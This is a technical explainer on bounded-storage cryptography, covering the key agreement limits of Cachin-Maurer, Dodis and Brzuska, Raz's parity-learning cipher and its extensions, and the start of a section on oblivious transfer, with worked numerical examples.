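In Cachin and Maurer's example, a source broadcasts 40 Gbit/s for about two days, so X has 8.6 × 10^15 bits. Eve can store half a petabyte, or 4.5 × 10^15 bits, which is a little over half of X. Alice and Bob each store 3.3 × 10^11 bits (about 39 GB), or one bit in every 26,000 of the broadcast.

On average, the two parties share 13 million positions, with a standard deviation of about 3,600. From the bits at those positions they derive a 61 KB key. Eve knows less than 10^−20 of a bit about this key, except with a probability of about one in a thousand. Each party announces 106 bits to describe a list of positions, and one of them also sends a 1.5 MB description of the hash function.

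Alice and Bob can agree on a key even though Eve has nearly 14,000 times as much storage as either of them, but most of what they store is wasted. Only one in 26,000 of the bits each stores is also stored by the other. The key is shorter than this set of common bits, because the proof guarantees only that Eve is missing about 4 per cent of them, although she is missing 48 per cent of X. Alice and Bob each store about 660,000 bits for every bit of key.

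The 39 GB figure also depends on Alice and Bob being able to recalculate their positions during the broadcast. If they had to store the positions, each one would take another 53 bits, and they would need about 2 TB each.

The failure probability of one in a thousand is high for cryptography, and reducing it takes much more storage. As in the shared-key scheme, the number of positions grows with the inverse square of the failure probability. Alice and Bob's storage grows only with the square root of the number of positions, but they would still need 39 TB each to reach one in a million.

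The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob read X without errors. If they don't, they can exchange extra information to correct the differences in their common bits before hashing them. The extra information helps Eve, but Cachin and Maurer note that methods exist for bounding how much.

### Why one broadcast gives a quadratic limit

X has to be longer than Eve's storage m, so if Alice and Bob each store n bits, they have fewer than n²/m positions in common. To have even one, they need m to be at most about n². A cleverer protocol might conceivably avoid this limit, for example by having Alice and Bob store XORs of many bits instead of single bits, or use a public conversation before the broadcast to coordinate what they store.

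The quadratic limit applies to every protocol with a single broadcast. Dziembowski and Maurer published a proof of this in 2004, but Louis Salvail and Christian Schaffner found an error in it. *The Bare Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski and Maurer, 2008) gave a corrected proof. It covers protocols in which Alice and Bob talk publicly before X disappears, apply any function to X, and talk again afterwards. The key they agree on can still contain only about n²/m bits of entropy, plus small corrections for the chance that their keys differ and for what Eve may learn.

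Eve attacks by making imitations of Bob's memory. She sees X and the public conversation, so she lacks only Bob's private random choices. With unlimited computing power, she can calculate the probability of each memory state he could have and sample from that distribution. Each sample takes up n bits, so she has room for m/n of them.

Suppose we place Bob's real memory and Eve's imitations in a row. Alice's memory can't be used to tell the real one from the imitations, because Eve drew them from the same distribution and Alice never saw Bob's private choices. Each memory in the row may add information about Alice's memory beyond what the earlier ones give. Alice has only n bits, so these contributions add up to at most n bits. There are m/n + 1 memories in the row, so at least one contributes less than n²/m bits.

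Since the memories are interchangeable, Bob's real one could equally be in that place, so Eve stores only the imitations before it. Given what she has stored, Alice's and Bob's memories share less than n²/m bits of information. By a theorem of Maurer's, they cannot use these memories to agree on a key with more secret information than that.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have 1,000 bits of memory and Eve has 10 million. Eve can then store 10,000 imitations of Bob's memory. Alice's memory can share at most 1,000 bits of information with Bob's real memory and the imitations combined, so at least one of these 10,001 memories accounts for less than 0.1 bits. That is too little for Alice and Bob to make a secret bit.

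Eve might stop before her memory is full because more information can sometimes make Alice's and Bob's data more closely related from her point of view. If Alice and Bob each toss a coin, the results are independent, but someone who knows their XOR can work out either result from the other. The proof guarantees that some number of imitations leaves Alice and Bob with very little in common, and Eve can find that number in advance because her computing power is unlimited.

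By this limit, agreeing on a 61 KB key against an adversary with half a petabyte of memory requires n² to be at least about 5 × 10^5 × 4.5 × 10^15, so Alice and Bob need at least about 6 GB each. The 39 GB in Cachin and Maurer's 1997 example is about seven times as much, so no protocol with a single broadcast could reduce the storage by more than roughly that factor. Even a one-bit key would need about 8 MB each. If Alice and Bob already share a key, the storage they need grows only with the logarithm of Eve's.

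If Alice and Bob have different amounts of memory, the product of the two amounts, in bits, must be at least about the size of Eve's memory. Against an Eve with 10^15 bits, Alice could in principle have only 1,000 bits and agree on a bit with Bob, a server with 10^12. At least one of them needs about the square root of Eve's memory or more.

Merkle's puzzles, a scheme that restricts Eve's time instead of her memory, has a similar quadratic limit. Alice publishes N puzzles, each of which takes N steps to solve and contains a numbered key. Bob solves one at random and announces its number, and Alice looks up the key. Eve must solve about half of the puzzles to find the right one, which takes her about N²/2 steps. Brzuska, Couteau and colleagues study the quadratic limit in *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* (2024) and put both schemes in a class of "birthday bound" protocols.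 The name refers to the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday, which arises because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size.

### Many long rounds

Later protocols also stayed within the quadratic limit, including Guan and Zhandry's 2019 protocol, which lets Alice and Bob process every bit of a long message. But the limit applies only to protocols with a single long round. In each long round, Alice and Bob can gain up to about n²/m shared bits. If m is much larger than n², this is far less than one bit, but they can repeat the round to gain more.

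Dodis and colleagues turned this into a protocol. In the simplest version, Alice sends Bob a random string X of k = 2m bits. She remembers one random position and the bit there, and Bob does the same with his own random position. After the transmission, they announce their positions. If the positions match, they share that bit; otherwise, they erase everything and start again with a new X.

Suppose Eve can store m = 500 bits, so X has k = 1,000 bits. If Alice and Bob each remember one position, their positions match with a probability of one in 1,000, so they need about 1,000 rounds and a million transmitted bits on average. If they each remember 30 positions, they have an average of 30 × 30/1,000 = 0.9 positions in common per round. The chance of having at least one in common is about 60 per cent, so they usually need only one or two rounds.

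Each position takes 10 bits to store, plus one for its value, so 30 positions take 330 bits, which is not much less than Eve's 500. The advantage becomes large only when X is much longer, because the length of a position grows with the logarithm of k. If Eve has 10^15 bits of memory and X has 2 × 10^15 bits, a position takes 51 bits instead of 10. The table shows how many rounds Alice and Bob then need for one common bit.

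| Memory each | Positions each | Average common positions per round | Rounds per common bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | 15,000 | 0.00000012 | 8.5 million |
| 1 MB | 154,000 | 0.000012 | 85,000 |
| 10 MB | 1.5 million | 0.0012 | 850 |
| 100 MB | 15 million | 0.12 | 9 |

With a tenth of the memory, they need 100 times as many rounds. The quadratic limit for this Eve is about 4 MB, so the memory sizes in the first two rows are too small for a single broadcast. Many rounds make these sizes workable in principle, but hardly practical. At 100 gigabits per second, one round takes five and a half hours, and two people with 1 MB each would wait more than 50 years for their first common bit. With 10 MB each, Alice and Bob have more memory than the quadratic limit, but they still need hundreds of rounds because they use 51 of every 52 bits to record positions.

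### From common bits to a key

One common bit can't yet serve as a key, because Eve may have stored it. Dodis and colleagues proved for this purpose that she can predict a random bit of X with probability at most 0.89, which guarantees only about 0.17 bits of min-entropy. The full protocol therefore has three stages.

In the first stage, Alice and Bob repeat the procedure until they have collected t common bits, where t grows with the desired security and the logarithm of m. In each round, Bob sends his list of positions. Alice picks at random a position that appears on both lists and tells Bob which it is, or tells him there is none.

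In the second stage, Alice announces a random seed, and both apply an extractor to their t common bits. Dodis and colleagues set the extractor to work with t/10 bits of min-entropy, well below the 0.17t bits just calculated. By the formula for extractors, 2,000 common bits then give a 100-bit key that is within 2^−50 of uniform from Eve's point of view.

The last stage is one more long round. Alice and Bob use the 100 bits as the short shared key for one of the locally computable extractors described earlier, such as Vadhan's, which stretches their key to a length proportional to their memory.

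Eve gains nothing from the failed rounds, because Alice and Bob never use the bits from those rounds. In each successful round, she sees 2m fresh random bits and has to decide which m bits of information to keep before she learns any positions.

In this way, m can be as large as 2^O(n), so Eve's memory can grow exponentially with Alice and Bob's. Alice and Bob need only enough memory for the collected bits and at least one position, so their memory has to grow with log m and with the desired security. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the protocol takes about λ × m/n² rounds when m is larger than n², where λ is the security parameter. The key's distance from uniform shrinks exponentially as λ grows. Each round is about 2m bits long, so the total communication is about λ × m²/n² bits. For the number of rounds to stay polynomial in n, m has to be polynomial in n too, but it can be any polynomial.

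Dodis and colleagues consider this surprising because it has no counterpart in ordinary cryptography, where key agreement against an Eve with limited time needs an unproven assumption. If her memory is limited instead, there is an unconditional protocol for gaps of any size. Dodis and colleagues also use repeated overlapping samples to build oblivious transfer, which protects Alice and Bob from each other. But the limit on Eve's storage now has to hold after every long round until the last one, and many rounds may take a very long time.

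### How many rounds are necessary

Any protocol in this model has to transmit more than m bits, since otherwise Eve could store everything. The many-round protocol transmits about m/n² times that amount. Dodis and colleagues proved that Alice and Bob cannot avoid transmitting much more than the minimum.

Eve cannot simply repeat Dziembowski and Maurer's attack in every round, for two reasons. She would need to store a new set of imitations each time, which would soon fill her memory. The amount that Alice and Bob have in common can also grow suddenly. Suppose that after one round they have the same 100-bit key with probability one in a million, and unrelated keys otherwise. On average they have almost nothing in common, but if they do have the same key, they can extract a great deal from the next long message.

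Dodis and colleagues instead show how to remove the first round from a protocol with little other change. In the original protocol, Alice begins by sending Bob a long message. In the modified protocol, Bob generates that message himself, exactly as Alice would have. He calculates the summary that Eve would have stored, chooses his own memory contents to fit it, and sends the summary to Alice with his reply. Alice then chooses memory contents that fit the summary, and the protocol continues as before.

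In the original protocol, Alice's and Bob's memories both came from the same message, while in the modified one they are independent given the summary. The original memories had at most n²/m bits of information in common beyond the summary, so by Pinsker's inequality the statistical distance between the two situations is at most about √(n²/m). Eve now sees the summary, but this doesn't help her because she could have calculated it from the original message and stored it in her memory.

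If m is a million times n², removing a round adds an error of about 1/1,000. A protocol with many fewer than 1,000 rounds would therefore still more or less work with all its rounds removed. But Alice and Bob cannot agree on a secret without communicating, so the protocol needs at least about 1,000 rounds, or √(m/n²) in general. Short rounds, in which Alice or Bob sends fewer than m bits, can be removed without adding error, so the bound applies to long rounds alone. The total communication must therefore be at least about m × √(m/n²).

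This result covers protocols that are secure against an Eve with unlimited working memory, who has to reduce what she knows to m bits only between rounds. Alice and Bob might do better against an Eve whose memory never exceeds m bits, and Dodis and colleagues proved a somewhat weaker bound for that case. Removing rounds makes Alice and Bob do some of Eve's calculations, so they need more memory, and Eve then needs more memory to attack the modified protocol. For a protocol with R rounds, she needs about R times as much. Replacing m with m/R in the original bound gives R ≥ √(m/(R × n²)), so R must be at least about the cube root of m/n².

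The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, as well as the factor λ in the protocol's cost.

| | Number of rounds | Total communication | Rounds if m/n² is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known protocol | m/n² | m × (m/n²) | 1,000,000 |
| Minimum against an Eve with unlimited working memory | (m/n²)^(1/2) | m × (m/n²)^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Minimum against an Eve with m bits at all times | (m/n²)^(1/3) | m × (m/n²)^(1/3) | 100 |

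Nobody knows where between these figures the true minimum lies. The square root in the second row comes from Pinsker's inequality. If removing a round introduced an error of only n²/m, the bound would match the protocol. The lower bounds apply even if Alice and Bob want only a single bit and agree on it only somewhat more often than Eve can guess it. The bound in the second row also allows Alice and Bob unlimited working memory, while the bound in the third assumes they stay within n bits throughout, so neither bound implies the other.

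### What one-way functions add

A protocol with one long round and a large gap between n and m is therefore impossible against an Eve with unlimited computing power. Brzuska and colleagues asked how much it would help to limit her computing power as well. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. Their assumption is mild by the standards of cryptography. One-way functions are enough for encryption between people who share a key, but nobody knows how to get ordinary key agreement from them alone.

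A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a random one. In Brzuska and colleagues' protocol, Alice holds a short seed and Bob holds a random position. Alice generates X from her seed instead of choosing it at random, and sends it to Bob. Bob stores the bit at his position and announces the position after Alice has finished sending X. Alice can recompute that bit from her seed, so she does not need to store it.

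Alice can supply the bit at every position, so she and Bob share every position he chooses, which removes the waste in the overlapping-sample protocol. As before, a single bit is not enough, and Bob has to store many to get a key. If Eve can store 10^15 bits and Bob stores 2,000 positions with their values, he uses about 13 KB, compared with the 4 MB that any unconditional protocol with one broadcast would need.

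An Eve with limited computing power can't exploit X not being truly random. If she could learn more about Bob's bits from the generated string than from a random one, her attack could be used to tell the two apart, which the generator rules out. And she can't learn enough about Bob's bits from a truly random string longer than her memory.

An Eve with unlimited computing power can break this protocol. She stores the first few hundred bits of X, which are normally enough to determine the seed, and tries every possible seed until one produces them. She can then calculate the bit at any position Bob announces. She could also keep those few hundred bits for decades and wait for a better algorithm, so the one-round protocol does not have everlasting security. *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* shows that a second streaming round can provide it. Alice and Bob could also get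 an initial key from ordinary public-key cryptography, but that requires a stronger assumption and has its own difficulties.

The assumption is also necessary. Brzuska and colleagues prove that if any protocol beats the unconditional limits, then one-way functions exist. In the attack where Eve draws imitations of Bob's memory, she needs unlimited computing power only to find random choices of Bob's that fit what she has seen, which amounts to inverting a function. Without one-way functions, she could do this in polynomial time, so the quadratic limit would apply even if her computing power were limited.

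For ordinary key agreement, the function takes four inputs: a coin toss b, Alice's random choices, Bob's random choices and an unrelated random key. It outputs the public conversation and a key, which is the real one if b is 0 and the unrelated one if b is 1. Anyone who could find a typical input for a given output would learn b most of the time, and so could tell the real key from a random one. Finding such an input must therefore be hard if the key agreement is secure. When Eve's memory is limited, she cannot store the whole conversation, so the argument has to work with a compressed version of it.

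This gives only a weak kind of one-way function, for which it is hard to choose at random among the inputs that produce a given output. Standard constructions turn it first into an ordinary one-way function and then into a pseudorandom generator. Brzuska and colleagues also had to work out how much memory each conversion takes, because Alice and Bob must run the result in their small memories.

Their main theorem is that, for every polynomial p, there are key agreement protocols secure against any Eve whose memory grows more slowly than p(n) and whose running time is polynomial in the security parameter, if and only if one-way functions exist. The theorem covers only protocols with a single long round, so it is consistent with the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, which achieves any polynomial gap without an assumption but needs about m/n² long rounds. Brzuska and colleagues extend their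 results to several streaming rounds, and to an Eve who must stay within her memory limit at all times.

| Protocol | Long rounds | Eve's computing power | Eve's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachin and Maurer | One | Unlimited | Less than about n² |
| Dodis and colleagues | About m/n², times λ | Unlimited | Up to 2^O(n) |
| Brzuska and colleagues, basic version | One | Polynomial time, now and later | Any polynomial in n |
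| Brzuska and colleagues, everlasting version | Two | Polynomial time during the protocol, unlimited afterwards | Any polynomial in n |

The one-round protocol based on one-way functions also sends only slightly more than m bits, which is close to the minimum. Two people who are willing to assume that one-way functions exist can therefore avoid nearly all of the rounds. Without that assumption they need many more, and it is still unclear how many. If m is a million times n², a protocol with far fewer than 1,000 rounds cannot be secure unless Eve's computing power or her working memory is also limited. The known unconditional protocol needs a million rounds times λ and logarithmic factors, or about five billion rounds for each shared bit against an Eve who can store 10^15 bits. Nobody has found an unconditional protocol in the range between, or shown that there can't be one.

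## Encryption based on the memory needed to learn a parity

Every scheme described so far needs at least one transmission that is too long for Eve to store. In 2016 the computer scientist Ran Raz found a cipher that doesn't. Eve can easily store any one ciphertext, but to find the key she would have to store a great many at once. The security proof comes from learning theory, which studies how much data and memory it takes to work out an unknown rule from examples.

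### Parity learning

A learner wants to find a secret string x of n random bits. Equations about x arrive one at a time. Each consists of a fresh random n-bit string a and a bit b, which is the parity (the XOR) of the bits of x at the positions where a has a 1. Suppose n = 3 and these equations arrive:

| a | b | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 0 |
| 011 | 1 | x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1 |

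XORing the first two equations gives x₃ = 1. The last equation then gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1, so x is 101.

This method is Gaussian elimination. It needs only slightly more than n equations, but storing them takes about n² bits. The learner can use less memory by simplifying the equations as they arrive, so that when j equations are stored, each contains exactly one of the first j unknowns. The coefficients of those unknowns follow a fixed pattern and don't need to be stored. The rest take about j × (n − j) bits, which peaks at n²/4 when j = n/2. For n = 1,000, the peak is 250,000 bits.

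A learner with very little memory can test candidates instead. She picks a value for x, checks it against new equations as they arrive, and moves on to the next value as soon as an equation rules it out. A wrong candidate satisfies each equation with probability ½, so rejecting it takes two equations on average. This method needs little more than n bits of memory, but it uses about 2^n equations on average.

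There are also strategies in between. If the learner keeps only equations in which the last quarter of a is all zeros, she has to solve for only 3n/4 unknowns, and her memory falls from n²/4 to 9n²/64 bits. But only one equation in 2^(n/4) qualifies. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured in 2015 that any learner needs either n²/4 bits of memory or 2^(n/4) equations. Strategies of this kind show that their constants were too large, but Raz later proved the general pattern.

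### Raz's theorem

Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many equations. More exactly, for any constant c below 1/20 there is a positive constant α such that a learner who has cn² bits of memory and sees at most 2^(αn) equations finds x with probability at most about 2^(−αn). The learner may have unlimited computing power, and the memory used to process the current equation does not count toward the limit.

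A proof with no unproven assumption is possible because the learner permanently loses any equation she does not store, although she can get new ones that are just as useful. In the usual problems of complexity theory, the algorithm can reread its input at any time, and the known lower bounds on running time with limited memory are less than quadratic.

The proof treats learning as a walk through a branching program, a diagram with one layer for each equation. Each layer has a point for every possible content of the learner's memory, so m bits of memory give at most 2^m points per layer. Each point has one arrow to the next layer for each equation that could arrive. The arrows can follow any rule, however hard it is to compute, so a branching program can represent any strategy that fits in that memory.

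Suppose first that the learner only ever remembers equations. Let n be 1,000, and choose one point at which she knows 200 independent equations. These can be XORed together in 2^200 ways, and she must know all the resulting combinations to reach that point. At each step she knows at most 2^200 combinations. The next equation brings her closer to the chosen point only if it is the XOR of a combination she already knows and one that belongs to that point. At most 2^400 of the 2^1000 possible strings meet this condition, so the chance is at most 2^−600. This has to happen 200 times, and it becomes slightly less likely each time. The probability of reaching the chosen point is therefore at most about 2^−140,000, multiplied by the number of ways to choose the 200 steps at which it happens.

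With 40,000 bits of memory, each layer has at most 2^40,000 points, far too few to make up for such a small probability.

But the learner might store something other than equations, such as majority values. Raz deals with this by splitting each point into several. Each new point stands for a set of equations, and if the learner has reached that point, x is nearly uniform among the strings that satisfy them. For n = 1,000, this multiplies the number of points by up to about 2^90,000. The chance of reaching a point with 200 equations is then about 2^(40,000 + 90,000 − 140,000), or 2^−10,000. At any other point, more than 2^800 values of x remain almost equally likely, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

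The margin of 10,000 also limits how many equations the proof covers. Each doubling of that number uses up another 600 of the margin, which allows between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 100,000 equations. If the learner has 20,000 bits, the margin is 30,000 and the proof covers about 2^50 equations. At 50,000 bits, which is n²/20, the margin is zero. The best known attack needs several times as much memory, so the true threshold may well be higher.

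### The parity cipher

Raz turned the theorem into a cipher for two people who share a random n-bit key x. To encrypt one bit:

1. Alice picks a fresh random n-bit string a and sends it openly.
2. She computes the pad bit b, the parity of the key bits at the positions where a has a 1.
3. She sends the message bit XORed with b.
4. Bob computes b in the same way and removes it.

In the worst case, Eve knows all the earlier messages and can work out their pad bits, which gives her a list of equations about x like the learner's. If her memory is below the threshold, she cannot find x. This also hides the next message, because the parity of randomly marked positions in x is a good extractor. The key is the extractor's unpredictable string and the public string a is its seed, whereas in the broadcast ciphers the key was the seed.

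With a key of 1,000 bits, a ciphertext is 1,001 bits long, and an Eve with 40,000 bits of memory can store 39 of them. Storing them does not help her at first, because the first 900 random strings are almost certain to be linearly independent, which makes the first 900 pad bits as good as a one-time pad. The equations determine the key only after about 1,000 messages, and by then Alice has sent a million bits, 25 times as much as Eve can store. The total traffic has to exceed Eve's memory, but a single ciphertext does not.

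The cipher lacks the everlasting security of the broadcast schemes, because Eve can store up to 39 complete ciphertexts of her choice and decrypt them if she later gets the key. Her memory must also stay limited for as long as Alice and Bob use the key, not just at the end of a broadcast, so Dodis and colleagues place the cipher in the streaming variant. Alice and Bob have to process every bit of the string a instead of reading a few positions.

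### What one encrypted bit costs

A 1,000-bit key is too short in practice. Its memory threshold is only 5 KB, and at that threshold the proof covers about 100,000 messages and does not rule out a roughly one in 20,000 chance that Eve finds the key. A 5,000-bit key raises the threshold to 125 KB and the number of messages to about 2^83.

Security against an adversary with an exabyte of memory (8 × 10^18 bits) requires a much longer key. Setting n²/25 equal to 8 × 10^18 gives n ≈ 1.4 × 10^10, so Alice and Bob each store a key of about 1.8 GB. Each encrypted bit also takes about 1.8 GB of traffic, because a is as long as the key. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would carry about seven encrypted bits a second, and a 1 KB message would take about 14 TB of traffic.

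Better constants could not help much, because Eve can break the cipher with n²/4 bits of memory. If she has an exabyte, n must be at least 5.7 × 10^9, or about 0.7 GB per encrypted bit.

Still, a cipher that relies on a single broadcast has to send more than an exabyte to protect even one bit. The parity cipher sends less for short messages, but for an n-bit message it sends n² bits, 25 times Eve's memory, and Raz notes that it then has no advantage over the older schemes.

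### Shorter keys or shorter ciphertexts

Eve can break the cipher if she can store about as many equations as the key has bits, because unlimited computing power lets her try every key against them. The key length multiplied by the traffic per message bit therefore has to exceed her memory. Alice and Bob can use a shorter key if they send more traffic per message bit, or a longer key if they send less, but the proof has to cover the new cipher.

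Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, proved that this kind of encryption is secure with shorter keys. Alice and Bob choose their secret from an agreed set of n-bit strings, so a short key is enough to identify it. Every parity must be nearly balanced on this set, meaning that it is 0 for about half of the strings and 1 for the rest. A key of j bits then protects against a memory of order jn (jn up to a constant factor), provided j grows faster than log n.

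They also studied sparse secrets, in which only s of the n bits are 1. The resulting cipher is much like hyper-encryption. Its key is a list of s secret positions, but the public string can be about s times shorter than Eve's memory. Alice and Bob can use the key only a limited number of times, and this limit grows exponentially with s.

*Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) covers the opposite case, in which the secret is an arbitrary n-bit string but each public string has only s ones. Alice needs to send only the positions of those ones, which take about s × log₂ n bits.

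| Cipher | Key length | Traffic per message bit | Order of Eve's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | n | n | n² |
| Kol and colleagues, balanced set | j | n | jn |
| Kol and colleagues, sparse secret | At most s log n | n | sn |
| Garg and colleagues, sparse public strings | n | s log n | sn |

Ignoring constant factors, security against an Eve with an exabyte of memory takes a terabyte of traffic per encrypted bit if the key is 125 KB. If the key is one terabyte and each public string contains a million ones, it takes about 5 MB per encrypted bit.

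Garg, Kothari, Liu and Raz proved that the memory threshold rises to order n²/ε when each equation's answer is right with a probability of only ½ + ε. If Alice added such noise to her cipher, Bob's bits would also be unreliable, and she would have to repeat each one about 1/ε² times. With ε = 0.1, the threshold would be ten times higher and the traffic about a hundred times higher. Making n about three times larger raises the threshold just as much with only three times the traffic.

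### Learning problems without equations

Raz's proof depends on linear equations, but *A Time-Space Lower Bound for a Large Class of Learning Problems* (Raz, 2017) extended the principle to many other problems, and Garg, Raz and Tal then strengthened the result. Both papers describe a learning problem as a table, with a column for each possible secret, a row for each possible question, and the answer (one of two values) in each cell. The learner receives random questions with their answers and has to find the secret's column.

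Garg and colleagues require every large part of the table to contain the two answers in nearly equal numbers. If this holds, up to an imbalance of 2^−r, for every part with at least a fraction 2^−p of the rows and 2^−q of the columns, then any learner needs either memory of order p × q or a number of examples exponential in r. For parities, p, q and r can all be proportional to n, which again gives Raz's memory bound of order n². Garg and colleagues also apply the theorem to low-degree polynomials and error-correcting codes, among other problems. The theorem also covers a learner that only predicts answers slightly better than chance, which is enough for Eve to break a cipher.

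The proof tracks the probability the learner assigns to each possible secret, and measures how much these probabilities overlap with those at a target memory state where the learner knows a lot about the secret. A typical example rules out half of the learner's probability and about half of the overlap, so rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 brings the overlap back to almost what it was. For parities, only examples whose probability is exponentially small in n can double the overlap. Reaching the target takes a number of doublings proportional to n, so the probability of reaching it is exponentially small in n². With fewer than about n² bits of memory, there are too few targets to make up for this small probability.

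These theorems assume that each example passes once, but if Alice had to resend her traffic, Eve would hear it again. Garg, Raz and Tal showed in 2019 that a learner who hears the whole stream twice needs either memory of order n^1.5 or at least about 2^√n equations. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) closed the remaining gap for any fixed number of passes, so a few repetitions do not let Eve manage with much less memory. *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) studies the same question for other kinds of learning, and *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) extends this kind of trade-off to optimization, but neither changes the threshold for the parity cipher.

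### Key agreement from parities

In 2019 Jiaxin Guan and Mark Zhandry used Raz's theorem to build protocols for people who share no key: key agreement, oblivious transfer (in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender learning which) and bit commitment (which lets someone fix a bit and reveal it later without being able to change it). Dodis and colleagues have since used the theorem to build authentication tags.

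Parities suit key agreement because anyone can XOR two equations about x to get a third, without knowing x. A protocol built on this needs only two messages:

1. Alice picks a random n-bit secret x and streams n + 100 random equations about it.
2. Bob tosses a coin for each equation. On heads, he XORs the equation into a running total, so he ends up with one combined equation, a string a′ and a bit b′.
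3. He sends a′ to Alice and keeps b′ as the key.
4. Alice computes b′ from x and a′.

Eve learns a′ only after the stream has ended. Bob's coin tosses make a′ uniformly random and independent of everything she saw before, except with probability about 2^−100. She is therefore in the same situation as when she attacks the next ciphertext of the parity cipher, and she cannot predict b′ without knowing x.

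Alice stores n bits and Bob n + 1, while Eve needs more than n²/25 to break the protocol, so it stays within the quadratic limit for a single long round. Alice and Bob always get the same bit, which overlapping samples don't guarantee because two random samples may have no position in common. Dodis and colleagues credit Guan and Zhandry's protocols with this perfect correctness and with needing fewer rounds.

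However, the stream contains about n² bits, which is 25 exabytes if Eve has one exabyte of memory. For a 128-bit key, Bob would keep 128 running totals, which take about 226 GB of memory. Eve's memory limit also has to hold throughout the stream, because each equation is short enough to store.

### Learners with quantum memory

Eve might also store qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Simulating q qubits takes about 2^q classical bits, so Raz's theorem by itself rules out only learners with up to about 2 log₂ n qubits, which is 67 qubits for the 1.8 GB key. A larger quantum memory could in principle have made the approach useless. Researchers already knew of classical protocols in the bounded storage model that an attacker can break with exponentially less quantum memory than classical memory.

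Liu, Raz and Zhan proved in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning with Classical-Quantum Hybrid Memory* (2023) that parity learning does not have this weakness. A learner needs either order n² classical bits, or order n qubits, or exponentially many equations. The qubit bound is not trivial, even though the answer is n bits long, because the learner can keep the answer in classical memory. For example, a learner with both n²/1,000 bits and n/1,000 qubits would still need exponentially many equations. With these constants, a key of about 11 GB is enough even if Eve has an exabyte of classical memory and up to 89 million qubits.

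Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to Guan and Zhandry's protocols, which makes them the first classical schemes for key agreement, oblivious transfer and bit commitment proven secure against quantum attackers with limited memory. In earlier work on such attackers, Alice and Bob sent quantum states.

The bound on qubits may be too low, because nobody has found a quantum learner that solves the problem with only order n qubits. *Optimal Stabilizer Testing and Learning with Limited Quantum Memory* (2026) bounds the memory needed for a related task in which the data are quantum. A tester with q qubits of memory needs at least order n − q copies to tell certain n-qubit states from random noise. The paper does not settle how many qubits Eve would need to break the parity cipher.

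## Oblivious transfer and joint computation between distrustful parties

Encryption and key agreement protect Alice and Bob from an outsider, but sometimes Alice and Bob need protection from each other. Suppose two companies each want to know whether both are interested in a merger, without revealing their own interest if the other has none. Encrypting their messages does not help, because the company that receives a message can decrypt it. A trusted third party could collect both answers and announce only the result, but the companies may not have anyone they both trust.

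Oblivious transfer can replace the third party. Alice has two messages, s₀ and s₁, and Bob has a choice bit c. Bob receives the message s_c and learns nothing about the other one, and Alice does not learn c. In the merger example, let x be 1 if Alice's company is interested and y be 1 if Bob's is. Alice sets s₀ = 0 and s₁ = x, and Bob sets c = y. If y is 0, Bob receives 0 whatever x is, and if y is 1, he receives x. His result is therefore 1 only if both companies are interested, and he can pass it on to Alice.

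### Why oblivious transfer is enough for any computation

Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that oblivious transfer is enough for any secure computation between two or more parties. Liu and Vusirikala, in *Secure Multiparty Computation in the Bounded Storage Model*, use a simpler method that shows why. Alice and Bob write the function they want to compute as a circuit of XOR and AND gates. They split every bit u in the circuit into two shares whose XOR is u. Alice holds u_A and Bob holds u_B, and each share alone is a random bit.

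XOR gates need no communication, because Alice and Bob can each XOR their own shares. For an AND gate with inputs u and v, they need shares of

(u_A ⊕ u_B)(v_A ⊕ v_B) = u_A v_A ⊕ u_B v_B ⊕ (u_A v_B ⊕ u_B v_A).

Alice can calculate the first term and Bob the second, but the part in brackets depends on both parties' shares. Alice picks a random bit r and prepares four messages, one for each pair of values Bob's shares could have. Each message is the value of the bracket for that pair, XORed with r. Bob uses oblivious transfer to get the message that matches his shares. Alice keeps r as her share of the bracket, and Bob keeps the message as his.

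For example, suppose Alice has u_A = 1, v_A = 0 and r = 1. Her messages for Bob's possible shares 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If Bob's shares are 01, he receives 0. Alice's share of the result is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and Bob's is 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Together these give 1, which is correct because u and v are both 1.

Six ordinary transfers, one for each pair of messages, are enough to let Bob choose one of four messages. Alice hides each message with three random mask bits, one for each pair that includes it. In each transfer, Bob chooses which of the pair's two mask bits to receive. To read a message, he must choose its mask bit in all three of its pairs, so he misses at least one mask bit for each of the other messages.

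This method is secure if Alice and Bob follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. Kilian's construction is also secure if one of them cheats.

### Why there has to be a limit

Alice and Bob cannot have unconditionally secure oblivious transfer over an ordinary, noiseless channel. If Alice cannot tell from their conversation which secret Bob chose, even with unlimited computing power, then there must be private random bits with which Bob would have sent exactly the same messages if he had chosen the other secret. After the conversation, a Bob with unlimited computing power can find such bits and use them to compute the other secret.

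In the bounded storage model, this calculation needs bits of X that Bob no longer has. The adversary is now a participant, so the limit of m bits applies to Bob instead of Eve.

Ding, Harnik and colleagues (2007), in *Constant-Round Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model*, introduce the idea with a deliberately wasteful protocol. Alice stores all of X, and Bob stores the first half if he wants s₀ or the second half if he wants s₁. Alice then applies an extractor to each half and uses the results as pads for the two messages. A cheating Bob who can store only 80 per cent of X must lack a substantial part of at least one half, so the pad from that half looks random to him. Alice learns nothing about Bob's choice because he never sends her anything.

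### Shrinking the protocol

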